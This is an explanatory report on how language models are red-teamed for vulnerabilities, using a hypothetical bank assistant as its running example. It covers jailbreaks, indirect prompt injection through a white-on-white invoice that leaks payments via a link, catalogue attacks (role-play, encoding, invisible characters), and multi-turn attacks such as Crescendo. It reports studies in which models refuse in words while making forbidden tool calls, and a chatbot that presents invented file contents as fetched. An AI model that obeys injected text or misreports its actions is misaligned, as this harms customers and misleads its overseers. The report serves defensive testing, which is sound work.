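# Who tests language models for vulnerabilities, and how the results serve security, development and compliance

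## What does it mean to test a language model for vulnerabilities?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies build these models into chatbots, search tools and customer-service systems, and some users try to misuse or manipulate them. Testing a language model for vulnerabilities means attacking it, with its owner's consent, to find inputs that make it break a rule. The rule may concern security (no customer may see another customer's data), safety (no help with building weapons) or the law. Practitioners often call the whole activity red teaming, a term that computer security took from the military, although they also run automated scans and borrow methods from older kinds of testing.

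### A bank's assistant

A hypothetical bank puts a customer assistant on its website. The bank bought access to the underlying model from its developer and built a system around it. A system prompt containing the bank's standing instructions precedes every conversation. A search function fetches passages from product terms, help pages and files that customers upload, and adds them to the model's input. An account tool lets the model look up balances and payments by issuing a structured command, known as a tool call, which ordinary software carries out. A filter checks incoming and outgoing messages.

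A tester must first name the target, the thing under test. The target could be the bare model, reached through the developer's interface, or the whole assistant with its instructions, filter, documents and tools. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets some input make the target break a stated security, safety or legal requirement. Suppose the bank requires the assistant to show account data only to the account holder. If a customer can obtain a neighbour's balance by claiming to be a branch manager, the assistant has a vulnerability. The false claim is a jailbreak, an input a user gives to make a model do what its rules forbid.

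Prompt injection works differently. A customer uploads an invoice to a bank's assistant and asks for a summary. White text on the white page instructs the assistant to add the customer's recent payments to a web link, and the assistant does so. The attacker is whoever wrote the invoice, not the customer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the weakness to systems joining untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party. Here, the model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the invoice as one run of text. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls a document rather than typing into the chat.

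After each attempt, a scorer decides whether the attack worked. The scorer can be a fixed rule (such as checking whether the assistant requested an account number that does not belong to this customer), a trained classifier, a second language model or a person. Testers record each confirmed failure as a finding, with the input, the output, the severity and the exact version of the target. The version matters because the bank's supplier may replace the model next month, and an engineer who then cannot reproduce the failure needs to know whether the bank fixed it or the model changed.

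### The bare model and the finished assistant

The bank's supplier has probably tested the model already, and relying on those results would save the bank money. But the results apply only partly to the bank's own use of the model, most visibly when the model has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 384 harmful requests each, first as plain chat and then in versions with tools available. The finance tools could place trades and start wire transfers, and fixed rules marked a call as unsafe if, for example, it lacked a required approval. Under ordinary prompting, between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model.

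The model with the 10% figure looked safe mainly because it seldom acted. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Another weakness of the study is that its tool prompts named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the model's ability to act. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had already addressed this problem by writing half of its prompts as goals, with no tool named. Naming the tool made a significant difference to safety for only one of the six models it tested. All six were leading models of early 2026, and all sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden call. This still happened in about one run in twenty when the system prompt included an instruction to check authorisation first.

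In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to call a search tool, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. A scorer that reads only the reply would pass all of these. If the bank's assistant declines to discuss a neighbour's account, the transcript is therefore poor evidence of safety unless someone has also read the log of tool calls.

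The disagreement can also go the other way, when the system stops something the model would have said or done. Cartagena and Teixeira added ordinary software that checked each call and blocked the forbidden ones. The share of runs in which private data reached the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models kept attempting forbidden calls at about the same rate, though the experiment could not have detected a change smaller than about ten points. A test of the model alone would count all those attempts as failures, including ones that no customer could exploit.

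Filters can produce an even wider gap. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a browser agent, 31.5% of prompt-injection attempts succeeded with the safeguards off and 0.5% with them on, according to figures VentureBeat reported from the system card, the developer's published test report. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result holds for Anthropic's own software, so a bank that buys the model and writes its own software around it can't assume the same protection.

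Testing a model alone and testing the application built on it can each reveal weaknesses that the other misses. *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, first alone and then inside a sales-analysis assistant made of six cooperating agents. An attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal succeeded against the model alone on 15 of 38 harmful goals. When the researchers inserted those 15 prompts at 29 points in the assistant's work, the success rate ranged from 13% to 87% depending on the point. Some goals that had failed against the model alone succeeded inside the assistant, and some attacks that had worked on the model alone failed there. The study tested one small model at a low reasoning setting and used another model as judge, so the percentages will not transfer to the bank, although the pattern probably will.

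*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teaming has concentrated on flaws in individual models and neglected the systems, users and organisations around them. It recommends that red teams question a project from the outset, starting with whether it needs AI at all.

### Red teaming and its neighbours

Several activities are described in the same terms of attack and assurance, so buyers of testing services can easily pay for one while expecting another. The activities differ in what they look for and what they produce.

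| Activity | What it looks for | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Failures that nobody has yet listed | Findings, and new attacks to reuse |
| Vulnerability scan | Known types of attack that work on this target | A report by type of attack |
| Benchmark | Performance on a fixed set of prompts | A score for comparing models |
| Conventional penetration test | Ways into computers, networks and software | Evidence, steps to reproduce, impact, advice on repair |
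| Audit | Whether an organisation meets stated criteria | A judgement with supporting records |

*Defining LLM Red Teaming*, from the chip and AI company NVIDIA, gives the fullest account of red teaming as a human craft. It draws on interviews with dozens of people who attack models, including security professionals, researchers, hobbyists and artists. They look for a model's limits without meaning harm, work by hand, share techniques and bring what the study calls an "alchemist mindset", which means they try things without first settling on a theory of how the model works. They may back off or open a new chat when they sense that a refusal is coming, and they keep trying small variations when they sense that the model is about to comply. The aim is discovery, and on this view a single success is enough to show that a failure is possible.

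NVIDIA also divides the work in two. Security red teaming covers attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, such as extracting the neighbour's balance, and needs people with a security background. Content-based red teaming looks for output that violates what NVIDIA calls a behavior contract, written or implied. One of its examples is a promise made on the owner's behalf. If a user talks a bank's assistant into offering a mortgage at 1%, no information has leaked, and lawyers are best placed to judge the damage.

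People disagree about whether red teaming must be manual. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection describes supplementing human attackers with automated ones in some categories of harm, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) surveys the literature on automating the work. A better criterion for red teaming is whether the tester, human or program, invents new attacks in response to what the target does. By that criterion, pasting in last year's prompts is scanning, even when a person does it.

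NVIDIA stores exploits from earlier work in garak, an open-source scanner that covers more than 120 categories of vulnerability, so that attacks that worked on one model can be tried on others. The attacks have to suit the system being tested. Using the example of a banking chatbot, Srivastava and colleagues warn that attacks from outside banking and finance can give a misleading picture of its security. According to NVIDIA, a low benchmark score reveals weaknesses, but even a perfect score does not show that a model is secure, because its developer may have trained it on the published prompts.

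A conventional penetration test of the bank would begin with its servers, open ports and software. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of how human testers use language models, describes the usual steps: map the possible entry points, choose an attack, build and run the exploit, check how far the damage reaches, and write the report. Such a test could find a flaw in the account database without sending the assistant a message. Red teaming also differs from an audit in method and in how people respond to it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats an old warning from computer security that treating red teaming as an audit may reduce what people disclose about possible weaknesses. The bank's engineers, for example, may be less willing to tell an inspector than a colleague where the assistant is fragile.

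### Two departures from ordinary software testing

A programmer testing a conventional function that calculates interest should get the same answer every time from the same input, and can check it with arithmetic. The bank's assistant can give different answers to the same input, and there is no calculation that shows whether they are right.

A language model usually chooses each next piece of text partly at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same attack can fail once and work the next time with nothing changed. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that the model resists the attack, though a single success proves that the vulnerability exists. If an attack has probability *p* of working on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works one time in fifty, the chance that twenty attempts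 all fail is about two in three, and a tester needs roughly 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

*AVISE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI security, repeats a criticism from earlier research that most frameworks for security testing of language models treat each run as an isolated event. Srivastava and colleagues caution that an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the scorer counts as successful, describes only the session that produced it and may change when the test is repeated.

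The other difference is that what counts as a failure depends on the policy of the organization using the model. If a bank's assistant tells a customer which of two savings accounts to open, that is a failure if the bank forbids personal financial advice, but it may be good service if the bank allows product comparisons. If nobody has written a policy, two careful testers can record opposite results without either being wrong.

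Published research often leaves this step out. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then ran eight common scorers on the same 1,040 replies from two models. A human annotator counted 4.2% of attacks as successful against one model and 5.0% against the other. The scorers' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them differed on which model was weaker.

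Some of the spread came from errors, such as a classifier flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs, and some came from different ideas of harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two scorers flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. A single author assigned the human labels, so they are a reference point rather than the truth, but the disagreement among the scorers does not depend on them.

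Developers can decide what counts as a violation before testing starts. Reflection derived its attack goals from its written safety policy, and its safety staff then used that policy to check the violations that the automated attackers had produced. For tool calls, the bank can go further and turn its policy into code, because a simple rule can detect a request for someone else's account number, though someone still has to decide which calls to forbid.

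### From war games to standards

The "red" in "red team" comes from the table-top game *Kriegsspiel*. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the Prussian army adopted the game in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team represented the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, using independent evaluators to play the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" to do much the same. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US military also set up red teams to challenge its own assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues think AI testing has largely lost this purpose.

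AI laboratories began using the term "red teaming" in 2022 and 2023 for exercises that had little in common. Feffer and colleagues compared six of them. DeepMind used language models to attack its model Gopher. Anthropic had crowd workers attack an early Claude and released 38,961 of their attacks. OpenAI and Microsoft brought in subject experts for GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and Anthropic did the same for national-security risks in Claude 2. Visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 attacked models from several companies. The results depended on who was on the team, and people under time pressure tended to return to whatever kind of harm was easy to produce. Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on scope, method or reporting, and concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

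The term "AI red teaming" entered US policy in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and counted discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that this definition went well beyond security and did not strictly require adversarial methods. Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Two months later, NIST published the glossary by Vassilev and colleagues, which still describes red teaming as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities.

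International standards bodies have since begun to write procedures for the practice. In November 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published a technical specification that applies existing software testing standards to AI systems. A companion document on red teaming, registered as a project in April 2025, is to cover terminology, attack vectors and how to plan and carry out an assessment. The bank can use a standard of this kind to scope an exercise and record its findings, but the improvisation that NVIDIA's interviewees regard as central to the work will be harder to prescribe.

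## Who runs the tests, and what does each group need from them?

Suppose a tester persuades a bank's assistant to reveal another customer's balance. The security team must decide whether the assistant stays online, an engineer must work out what to change, and the compliance department must establish whether the bank has breached a legal duty. The company that supplied the model will want to know whether the weakness lies in the model, because its other customers would then have the same problem. A screenshot of the conversation may be enough for the security team to act on, but it gives the engineer little to work with. The compliance department also needs a dated record of what the bank had tested and who approved the launch.

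These groups also differ in which mistakes hurt them most. A test can miss a real failure or report one that did not happen. Setting a scorer to flag more replies usually reduces misses but adds false alarms. A security team will often accept that trade, but an engineer who has to investigate every alarm by hand may not.

### Inside the developer and the deployer

The developer is the organisation that creates or adapts a model or system, and its red team attacks the model before anyone else builds on it. This team has the widest access of any group, since it can test the model with its safeguards removed and ask colleagues to retrain it, but it knows much less about how customers will use the model. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, an interview study published by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues in February 2025, includes an expert in auditing algorithms who said that it is hard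 even to define a harm without knowing the uses. Any failure the developer misses may carry over into every product that relies on the model. Even so, one AI safety practitioner in the study said that her team ran a full exercise only for major releases, because repeating it for every small change of settings would cost too much and slow down experiments.

The deployer, here the bank, puts the system into use. Its security team can start from a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what access they have and what they could damage. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a threat model close to the bank's situation, in which attackers use prompt injection to get private data out of a company assistant that can send emails. To test for this, the bank's team needs the whole assistant, with its tools and logs. The team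 usually reaches the model only through the supplier's interface, so it can observe the model's behaviour but cannot inspect or retrain the model.

Product engineers need to know whether their latest change broke anything, so they need small tests that run often and findings they can reproduce. False alarms are the biggest problem for them, because engineers who have chased several tend to stop reading the reports. In some companies, engineers also do the testing. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, includes three engineers who also worked as red teamers and a product manager responsible for testing an education product. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of the work.

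Testers inside a company also depend on managers who may not want bad news. One outsourced red teamer in the Chinese study had made a system produce fake weather disasters. The company's leaders first thought the material might work as social media promotion, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said, meaning the defenders. This is one person's account, and the researchers found some participants through other participants, so we can't tell from it how common such interference is. But the study identifies organisational resistance, inertia and mediocrity as three forces that shape red teaming.

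Compliance staff decide whether the bank can show that it met its obligations. Internal auditors check whether the controls that compliance relies on actually operated. Both work mainly from records, and one striking example from a red team is not enough for either. An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that nobody can make a policy on one example, and that proving a system safe takes a separate phase of measurement after red teaming. An auditor would make a serious mistake by relying on a record that a filter was working when it had been off for a month.

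### Outside the two organisations

Outside testers range from contractors with special access to members of the public using the ordinary chat window. They decide what to report and how serious it is, but a company that has received two mistaken reports from a researcher may ignore the third. Some contractors told Singh and colleagues that they had kept quiet about a safety problem because they feared that reporting it to the company would bring it under their confidentiality agreement and stop them writing about it later. Companies also rarely told contractors which problems had been fixed, so contractors could not learn which of their findings had been useful.

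Government institutes, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, advise governments and developers on serious risks. They need results they can compare across developers, preferably before a major release. Regulators decide whether to investigate a company or order changes. Before a case begins, their greater risk is missing harm, but after that a false alarm becomes a serious problem because their evidence has to hold up when the company's lawyers challenge it.

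A smaller bank that wants to buy the finished assistant must choose a product and negotiate terms, often after seeing only a demonstration. An insurer must set a price and decide what to exclude. It would presumably learn more from how often failures occur and what they cost than from a list of attacks. Civil society groups decide which harms to publicise, campaign against or take to court, and usually have only the access that any customer has.

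The table's entries for government institutes, buyers and insurers, and most of the entries for regulators and internal audit, are inferred from the decisions these groups face.

| Group | Decision | Evidence needed | When | Access to the target | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's red team | What to fix before release | New failures, with severity and range of uses affected | Before releases and major updates | Model internals, with safeguards on or off | Missed failure |
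| Deployer's security team | Whether to go live, and with which permissions | Attacks that work on the whole system, with tool logs | Before deployment and after changes | Whole system, but the model only through an interface | Missed failure |
| Product engineers | Which change to make or undo | Reproducible findings, compared by version | At every change | Code, prompts, logs and a test copy | False alarm |
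| Compliance and internal audit | Whether the organisation met its requirements | Dated records linking requirement, test, result and repair | Before approval and at reviews | Records and staff, seldom the target | Missed failure |
| Outside testers | What to report, and how urgently | Enough detail to confirm a failure | During a contract, or after release | From public chat to full internals | False alarm |
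| Government institutes | Whether to warn of a serious risk | Results comparable across developers | Before major releases, and later | Whatever the developer agrees to | Missed failure |
| Regulators | Whether to investigate or order changes | Evidence tied to a legal duty | After filings, complaints or incidents | Documents first, the target less often | Missed failure in supervision, false alarm in enforcement |
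| Buyers | Whether to buy, and on what terms | Results for a similar use, with scope and version | Before signing and renewal | Demonstration or trial | Missed failure |
| Insurers | What to cover, and at what price | Frequency and cost of failures | Before cover begins and at renewal | Questionnaires and reports | Missed failure |
| Civil society | What to publicise or challenge | Results for each affected group | While others design the tests, and after release | Public version | Missed failure |

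### ETSI's division of the work

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives the clearest published answer to who should test. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it in December 2025 as EN 304 223. The standard defines five roles. Developers create or adapt models and systems. System operators deploy and maintain a system in their own infrastructure. Data custodians control the data that a system uses. The other two roles are end-users and "affected entities", which include people who never use the system.

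One organisation can hold several roles. The bank is a system operator, and it is probably also a developer, since ETSI counts anyone who creates or adapts a *system* as one. The bank wrote the system prompt and connected the account tool, although it did not train the model.

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must meet, and "should" for recommendations. The difference matters in the provisions on testing.

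| Provision | Who | Force | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developer | Shall | Ensure that every model, application or system they release has undergone testing as part of a security assessment |
| 5.2.5-2 | Deployer | Shall | Test before deployment, with support from the developer |
| 5.2.3-3 | Both | Shall | Re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developer | Shall | Tell the deployer about security threats that the developer cannot resolve |
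| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Should | Use independent security testers with relevant technical skills |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developer | Should | Share findings from testing with the deployer |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developer | Should | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
| 5.4.1-3 | Developer | Should | Help the deployer assess model changes, for example by giving early access |

ETSI therefore requires both the supplier and the bank to test, but only recommends most of the information sharing between them. The bank has to re-run evaluations and test its own system, so filing its supplier's test report is not enough. The supplier must disclose the threats it could not resolve, but it can withhold its other findings, including weaknesses it believes it has fixed, and still conform.

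Updates create a similar mismatch. ETSI requires deployers to tell end-users before they update a model. The bank can do that only if it hears about the change first, but the developer's firm duty to notify deployers covers only security updates. ETSI also does not define a "major" update. A supplier might consider a change in how readily the model uses tools minor, even though it could be the change in the release that matters most to the bank.

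EN 304 223 sets no minimum number of attacks and no pass mark. ETSI covers conformance assessment in a companion specification, TS 104 216.

### What falls between the bank and its supplier

The supplier can test what the model does in general. It can try thousands of jailbreaks, look for dangerous knowledge and check whether the model reveals its training data. It can also compare the model with and without safety training, which no customer can do. But it cannot test the bank's account tool, which it has never seen, and it does not know that the bank forbids personal financial advice.

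Only the bank can test whether the account tool checks the customer's identity before it returns a balance, or upload a poisoned invoice to see how its own filter, search function and model handle it together. The bank also wrote the policy, so only the bank can decide whether a reply about savings accounts broke it.

Finding some failures takes knowledge from both the supplier and the bank. Suppose the supplier's red team discovered in March that the model followed instructions laid out as a table of figures. The supplier retrained the model, saw the attack fail in its own tests and closed the case without telling the bank. In June the bank's team tested invoices with instructions hidden in ordinary sentences, and the filter caught all of them. But the filter couldn't detect instructions in a table, and the retrained model still followed them in about one of every thirty attempts. The supplier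 had no account tool to test the attack on, and the bank, which did, didn't know about the tables. Even if the bank had tried a table twenty times, it would have had about an even chance of seeing no failure.

The bank's findings may also fail to reach the supplier. If the bank discovers the weakness and adjusts its filter, its customers are safer, but other companies that use the same model remain exposed until somebody tells the supplier. ETSI requires developers and deployers to publish a policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities, so the bank would know where to send its finding, but no provision requires the bank to send it.

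Then the supplier replaces the model. The new version refuses more harmful requests in chat, which the supplier reports as an improvement, but it also calls tools more readily. Gupta and colleagues found that one model looked safe mainly because it seldom acted. An update that makes the bank's assistant act more often could therefore make it both more useful and more dangerous. The supplier's chat tests would not reveal the danger, and the bank's June results are for the old model.

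A model developer told Singh and colleagues that the people who know how to reduce harm work far upstream of those with the power to do it. She could change a model's training data but could not see what customers did with the model afterwards. A security specialist added that the fix for a weakness in a model is often to change the software around it, which in this example belongs to the bank. Sharing findings would therefore help even when the supplier has no fix, because the bank could remove a permission or add a check.

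### Who takes part, and whose harms they look for

When two companies divide the work between them, people outside both are still left out. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a joint project of the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and on observation of three public events: the red-teaming contest at DEF CON in August 2023, which the Alliance helped to host; a test of election answers in January 2024; and a gathering in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, in February 2024. The researchers started with people in their own networks and asked them to suggest others, without aiming for a representative sample. The study is good evidence of the disagreements among testers in 2023 and 2024, but weak evidence of how many held each view.

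Interviewees described three kinds of expertise. AI expertise means knowing how models work and where they tend to break. Domain expertise lets people such as doctors recognize when a fluent answer is medically wrong. Cultural expertise comes from living in a particular community. At DEF CON, a community college student asked a model about her small home town in India, a question a security engineer would have had no reason to try, and got only a general answer.

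The interviewees disagreed about which expertise matters most. A specialist in AI governance complained that companies recruited people "off the street" and asked why anyone should trust their results. An expert in auditing algorithms argued that because anyone can use these tools, computer scientists are a poor guide to what ordinary users will do. Both could be right about different failures at the bank. Getting past the account tool's identity check takes technical skill, but someone who knows pensioners would more easily notice that the assistant misunderstands a pensioner's question about a late payment.

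Instructions also narrow what testers look for. Anthropic asked crowd workers to make its model behave badly and let them judge what was harmful, while the DEF CON organisers gave participants 21 categories. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that a list helps testers cover known problems, but that they rely on it even when the organisers invite them to look further. Another objected that a list imposes the company's values on workers hired for their different perspectives. Open instructions have a drawback too. Some of Anthropic's crowd workers, who earned more by finishing more tasks, reused one template for insults and changed a word each time.

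The choice of testers also affects organisations that reuse other people's attacks instead of hiring testers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Nineteen worked on single prompts rather than longer conversations. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through possible inputs, where success meant finding many varied attacks that worked.

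The researchers excluded projects on security exploits, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed to take part, so their results are weak evidence about corporate security teams. But the results are relevant to the public prompt collections that such teams may download. A bank could run thousands of these prompts and learn almost nothing about how a model responds to a customer who becomes confused over ten messages. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that most such collections are in English and come from institutions in richer countries.

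Even a varied team has to guess how people will use a model. An academic who audits algorithms told Singh and colleagues that testers try as many things as they can, whereas customers use the model for everyday tasks. He argued that an image generator's tendency to draw nurses only as white women matters less if nobody asks it for pictures of nurses. He wanted a second evaluation after release, based on what real users do and what happens to them.

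### What civil rights groups ask for

Affected groups have begun to state their own requirements. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other American organisations asked NIST to include discrimination testing in its guidance on evaluating language models. They want evaluations in fields such as housing, lending and employment to cover both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment occurs when a model gives different outputs for identical inputs because of race, sex, disability or another legally protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice leaves a protected group worse off.

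Most of the attacks described so far would not detect either. Suppose two customers with the same income and savings ask the bank's assistant about mortgages, and the only difference is a name that suggests their ethnicity. The assistant mentions a cheaper loan to only one of them. Both replies are polite and accurate, so a scorer that reads one reply at a time will pass them both and miss the difference between them. Because the model's answers vary by chance, the bank would need to compare many such pairs to see whether the difference persists.

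Testing for disparate impact requires a different comparison, because the bank's filter might apply one rule to every message and still block more questions from customers who write in a dialect. This concern has some support in research that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues summarise. Hofmann and colleagues found that language models assigned less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African American English than to those of standard American English.

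The signatories want developers and deployers to report results separately for each protected group, since an average can hide a failure that affects only one. They ask for benchmarks that test for steering, in which a system directs people towards or away from certain neighbourhoods, and for patterns that resemble redlining, the old practice of denying loans to whole districts. They also want legal and compliance staff to help decide what a test measures, instead of receiving the results once engineers have finished. Their other requests include monitoring after deployment and advice on what an organisation should do when an evaluation finds harm.

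NFHA bases part of its case on its own trial, in which several language models recommended houses to potential buyers. Staff who read the raw data found invented information and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA gives no count of these errors, so the trial doesn't show how often automated scoring misses them. NFHA also ran into a practical problem that would affect the bank. Its judge was another language model, which the supplier can withdraw at any time. If that happened to the bank, it would have to score last year's replies again with the new judge to find out whether its assistant treats customers more fairly this year, and it could do so only if it had kept those replies.

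## How are the tests carried out?

Testing a language model follows the same steps whether a person types one attack or a program sends thousands. The tester chooses a requirement, produces an input that might make the model break it, sends the input, and captures the model's reply and any actions it takes. A scorer then judges the result, and someone confirms and records any apparent failures. Testing methods differ mainly in where the inputs come from.

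### One test from requirement to record

The bank requires its assistant to show account data only to the account holder. Before testing this, the tester has to decide what counts as a breach. Here, it is a breach if the assistant calls the account tool with an account number that does not belong to the logged-in customer, or if its reply contains another customer's data. The tester works on a copy of the assistant filled with invented customers and gives one of them, the neighbour, an unusual balance of £4,317.62, so that a program can easily search every reply for it.

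The tester first asks for the neighbour's balance without any trick. If the assistant answers, the bank has a problem that no attack caused. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, which documents an experimental feature of NVIDIA's scanner, recommends this check because otherwise nobody can tell whether an attack made a difference. The feature also separates the behaviour a tester wants to provoke from the technique used to provoke it. The bank's tester could then try the same false claim of authority against balances, payments and addresses, or ten techniques against balances alone.

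The attack should reach the assistant by the same route as a customer's message, including through the filter. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, a guide from the makers of a testing tool, advises testing end to end in a setting close to the live one. The tester saves the reply, every tool call with its details, the passages the search function fetched, the filter's decisions and the version of each part. Technical errors need their own category, because a request that timed out could otherwise be mistaken for a refusal. According to garak's *Reporting*, the scanner keeps a separate count of outputs it cannot score and leaves them out of the total.

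If the scorer reports a breach, a person reads the conversation and the tool log, then repeats the attack in a new conversation. The person also checks whether the balance is real. If the assistant made up the figure, it has misled a customer but has not leaked anyone's data, so the problem needs a different fix. The finding should include the number of attempts and the scorer used.

*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), from the security company NVISO, gives a small worked example. The chatbot it tested had three imitation tools, which reported the weather, fetched company documents and sent email. Ordinary users were allowed to use only the weather tool. The application told the model each user's role and relied on the model to enforce the permissions, with no check in the code. The automatic grader passed 93.33% of the tests, but a manual review found a failure it had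 missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. These percentages fit a run of fifteen tests, with one failure before the review and two after it.

In one failed test, the user asked for a file of airline contract rates, and the chatbot replied with what it presented as the contents. The grader took the reply as proof that the chatbot had fetched the file. But a model can invent the contents of a file it never opened, so a tester would need the tool log to confirm whether the chatbot had fetched it.

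### Attacks by hand and from a catalogue

Experts testing by hand can find failures that nobody has described yet, but they work slowly and rarely have the patience to try hundreds of small variations. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) added in *garak* that such improvised testing is hard to repeat and requires scarce skills. Their scanner lets people without those skills run known attacks.

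The catalogue includes several general types of attack. Role-play attacks ask the model to play a character with no rules. Encoding attacks rewrite a request in a form that the model can decode but a filter may not recognise. Other attacks hide text in invisible characters, or use repetition to make the model reproduce its training data.

garak divides the work among interchangeable parts. A generator, despite its name, is the connection to the target and not the source of the attacks. A probe sends prompts that look for one kind of weakness, and a detector checks the replies for it. Optional parts called buffs alter the prompts, for instance by paraphrasing or translating them. A harness runs each probe and then passes the replies to the detectors that the probe names, as garak's reference guide explains. According to garak's package page for version 0.18.0, the scanner has more than 190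 probes and collects five replies to each prompt by default. It saves every attempt in a report and the successful attacks in a separate "hit log".

The bank could connect garak to its assistant and get results the same day. Most would concern general weaknesses, because the catalogue contains nothing about the bank's customers or its policy on financial advice. In 2024 Derczynski and colleagues said garak did not deal with faults in the wider system, such as weak access controls. The current version can test complete applications and includes probes for agents, but the bank would still have to add its own requirements.

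Catalogues also go out of date as developers train their models to resist published attacks. Varying the old prompts helps to some extent. Srivastava and colleagues describe JailBench, a Chinese-language collection in which a program expanded 540 harmful requests into 10,800 jailbreak attempts. The larger set covers many more ways of asking but adds no new types of harm.

### Attacks written for one application

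promptfoo, another open-source tool, can write attacks from a description of the system. As Promptfoo's *Architecture* sets out, a plugin produces attacks on one type of weakness and a strategy changes how they reach the target. For example, a plugin might write a request for another customer's data, and a strategy might encode it or spread it over a conversation. A grader, usually a language model, decides whether the assistant's response passes.

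Two of the plugins NVISO used match the bank's main worry. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* explains that one checks whether an agent can reach data outside its permitted scope, such as a neighbour's balance. The other checks whether a user can make the agent perform a forbidden function, such as closing an account. A third plugin tests whether the agent respects the permissions attached to each role. By default, promptfoo writes five tests for each plugin, which would account for NVISO's fifteen tests.

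The bank can also supply its own policy, and promptfoo will write attacks to test whether the model follows it, as Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes. The same page shows how to adjust the grader with written guidance and sample answers. In one finance example, the grader should pass a reply that discusses funds by name and fail only specific investment advice. The bank's lawyers could write a similar rule for savings accounts before testing begins.

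These attacks fit the application better than a general catalogue does, but they can only be as complete as the description. If the bank forgets to mention that customers upload files, the tool may never test an upload. The configuration guide gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as the default model for writing attacks, and Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications* gives it as the default grader. Users can replace either model, but if they keep both defaults, a type of failure that GPT-5 doesn't recognise could be absent from the attacks and also missed by the grader.

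promptfoo's standard design requests attacks from a cloud service and uses earlier attempts as context for later ones. A bank would have to check what information leaves its network, which is another reason to fill the test copy with invented customers. OpenAI's *Red teaming* directs developers to promptfoo for open-source testing and recommends combining such tests with ordinary evaluations of whether a system behaves as intended.

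### Conversations steered by an attacking model

Some attacks need several messages. An attacking model can conduct the conversation by writing a message, reading the target's reply and trying again, while a judge model assesses whether each attempt succeeded or came closer. Crescendo, a common approach, starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps. Another, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, develops several versions of an attack at once, drops those that go off topic and builds on the most promising.

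Srivastava and colleagues say that older models often, but not always, make better attackers, because newer ones are more likely to refuse to write a harmful prompt. They recommend a newer model as the judge, since judging requires a better grasp of context.

When NVISO repeated its tests with an attacking model that revised its prompts, the pass rate fell from 86.66% to 73.3%. If there were fifteen tests, four failed instead of two. Each of these tests can involve many calls to paid models, which helps explain why Promptfoo says a single run can cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

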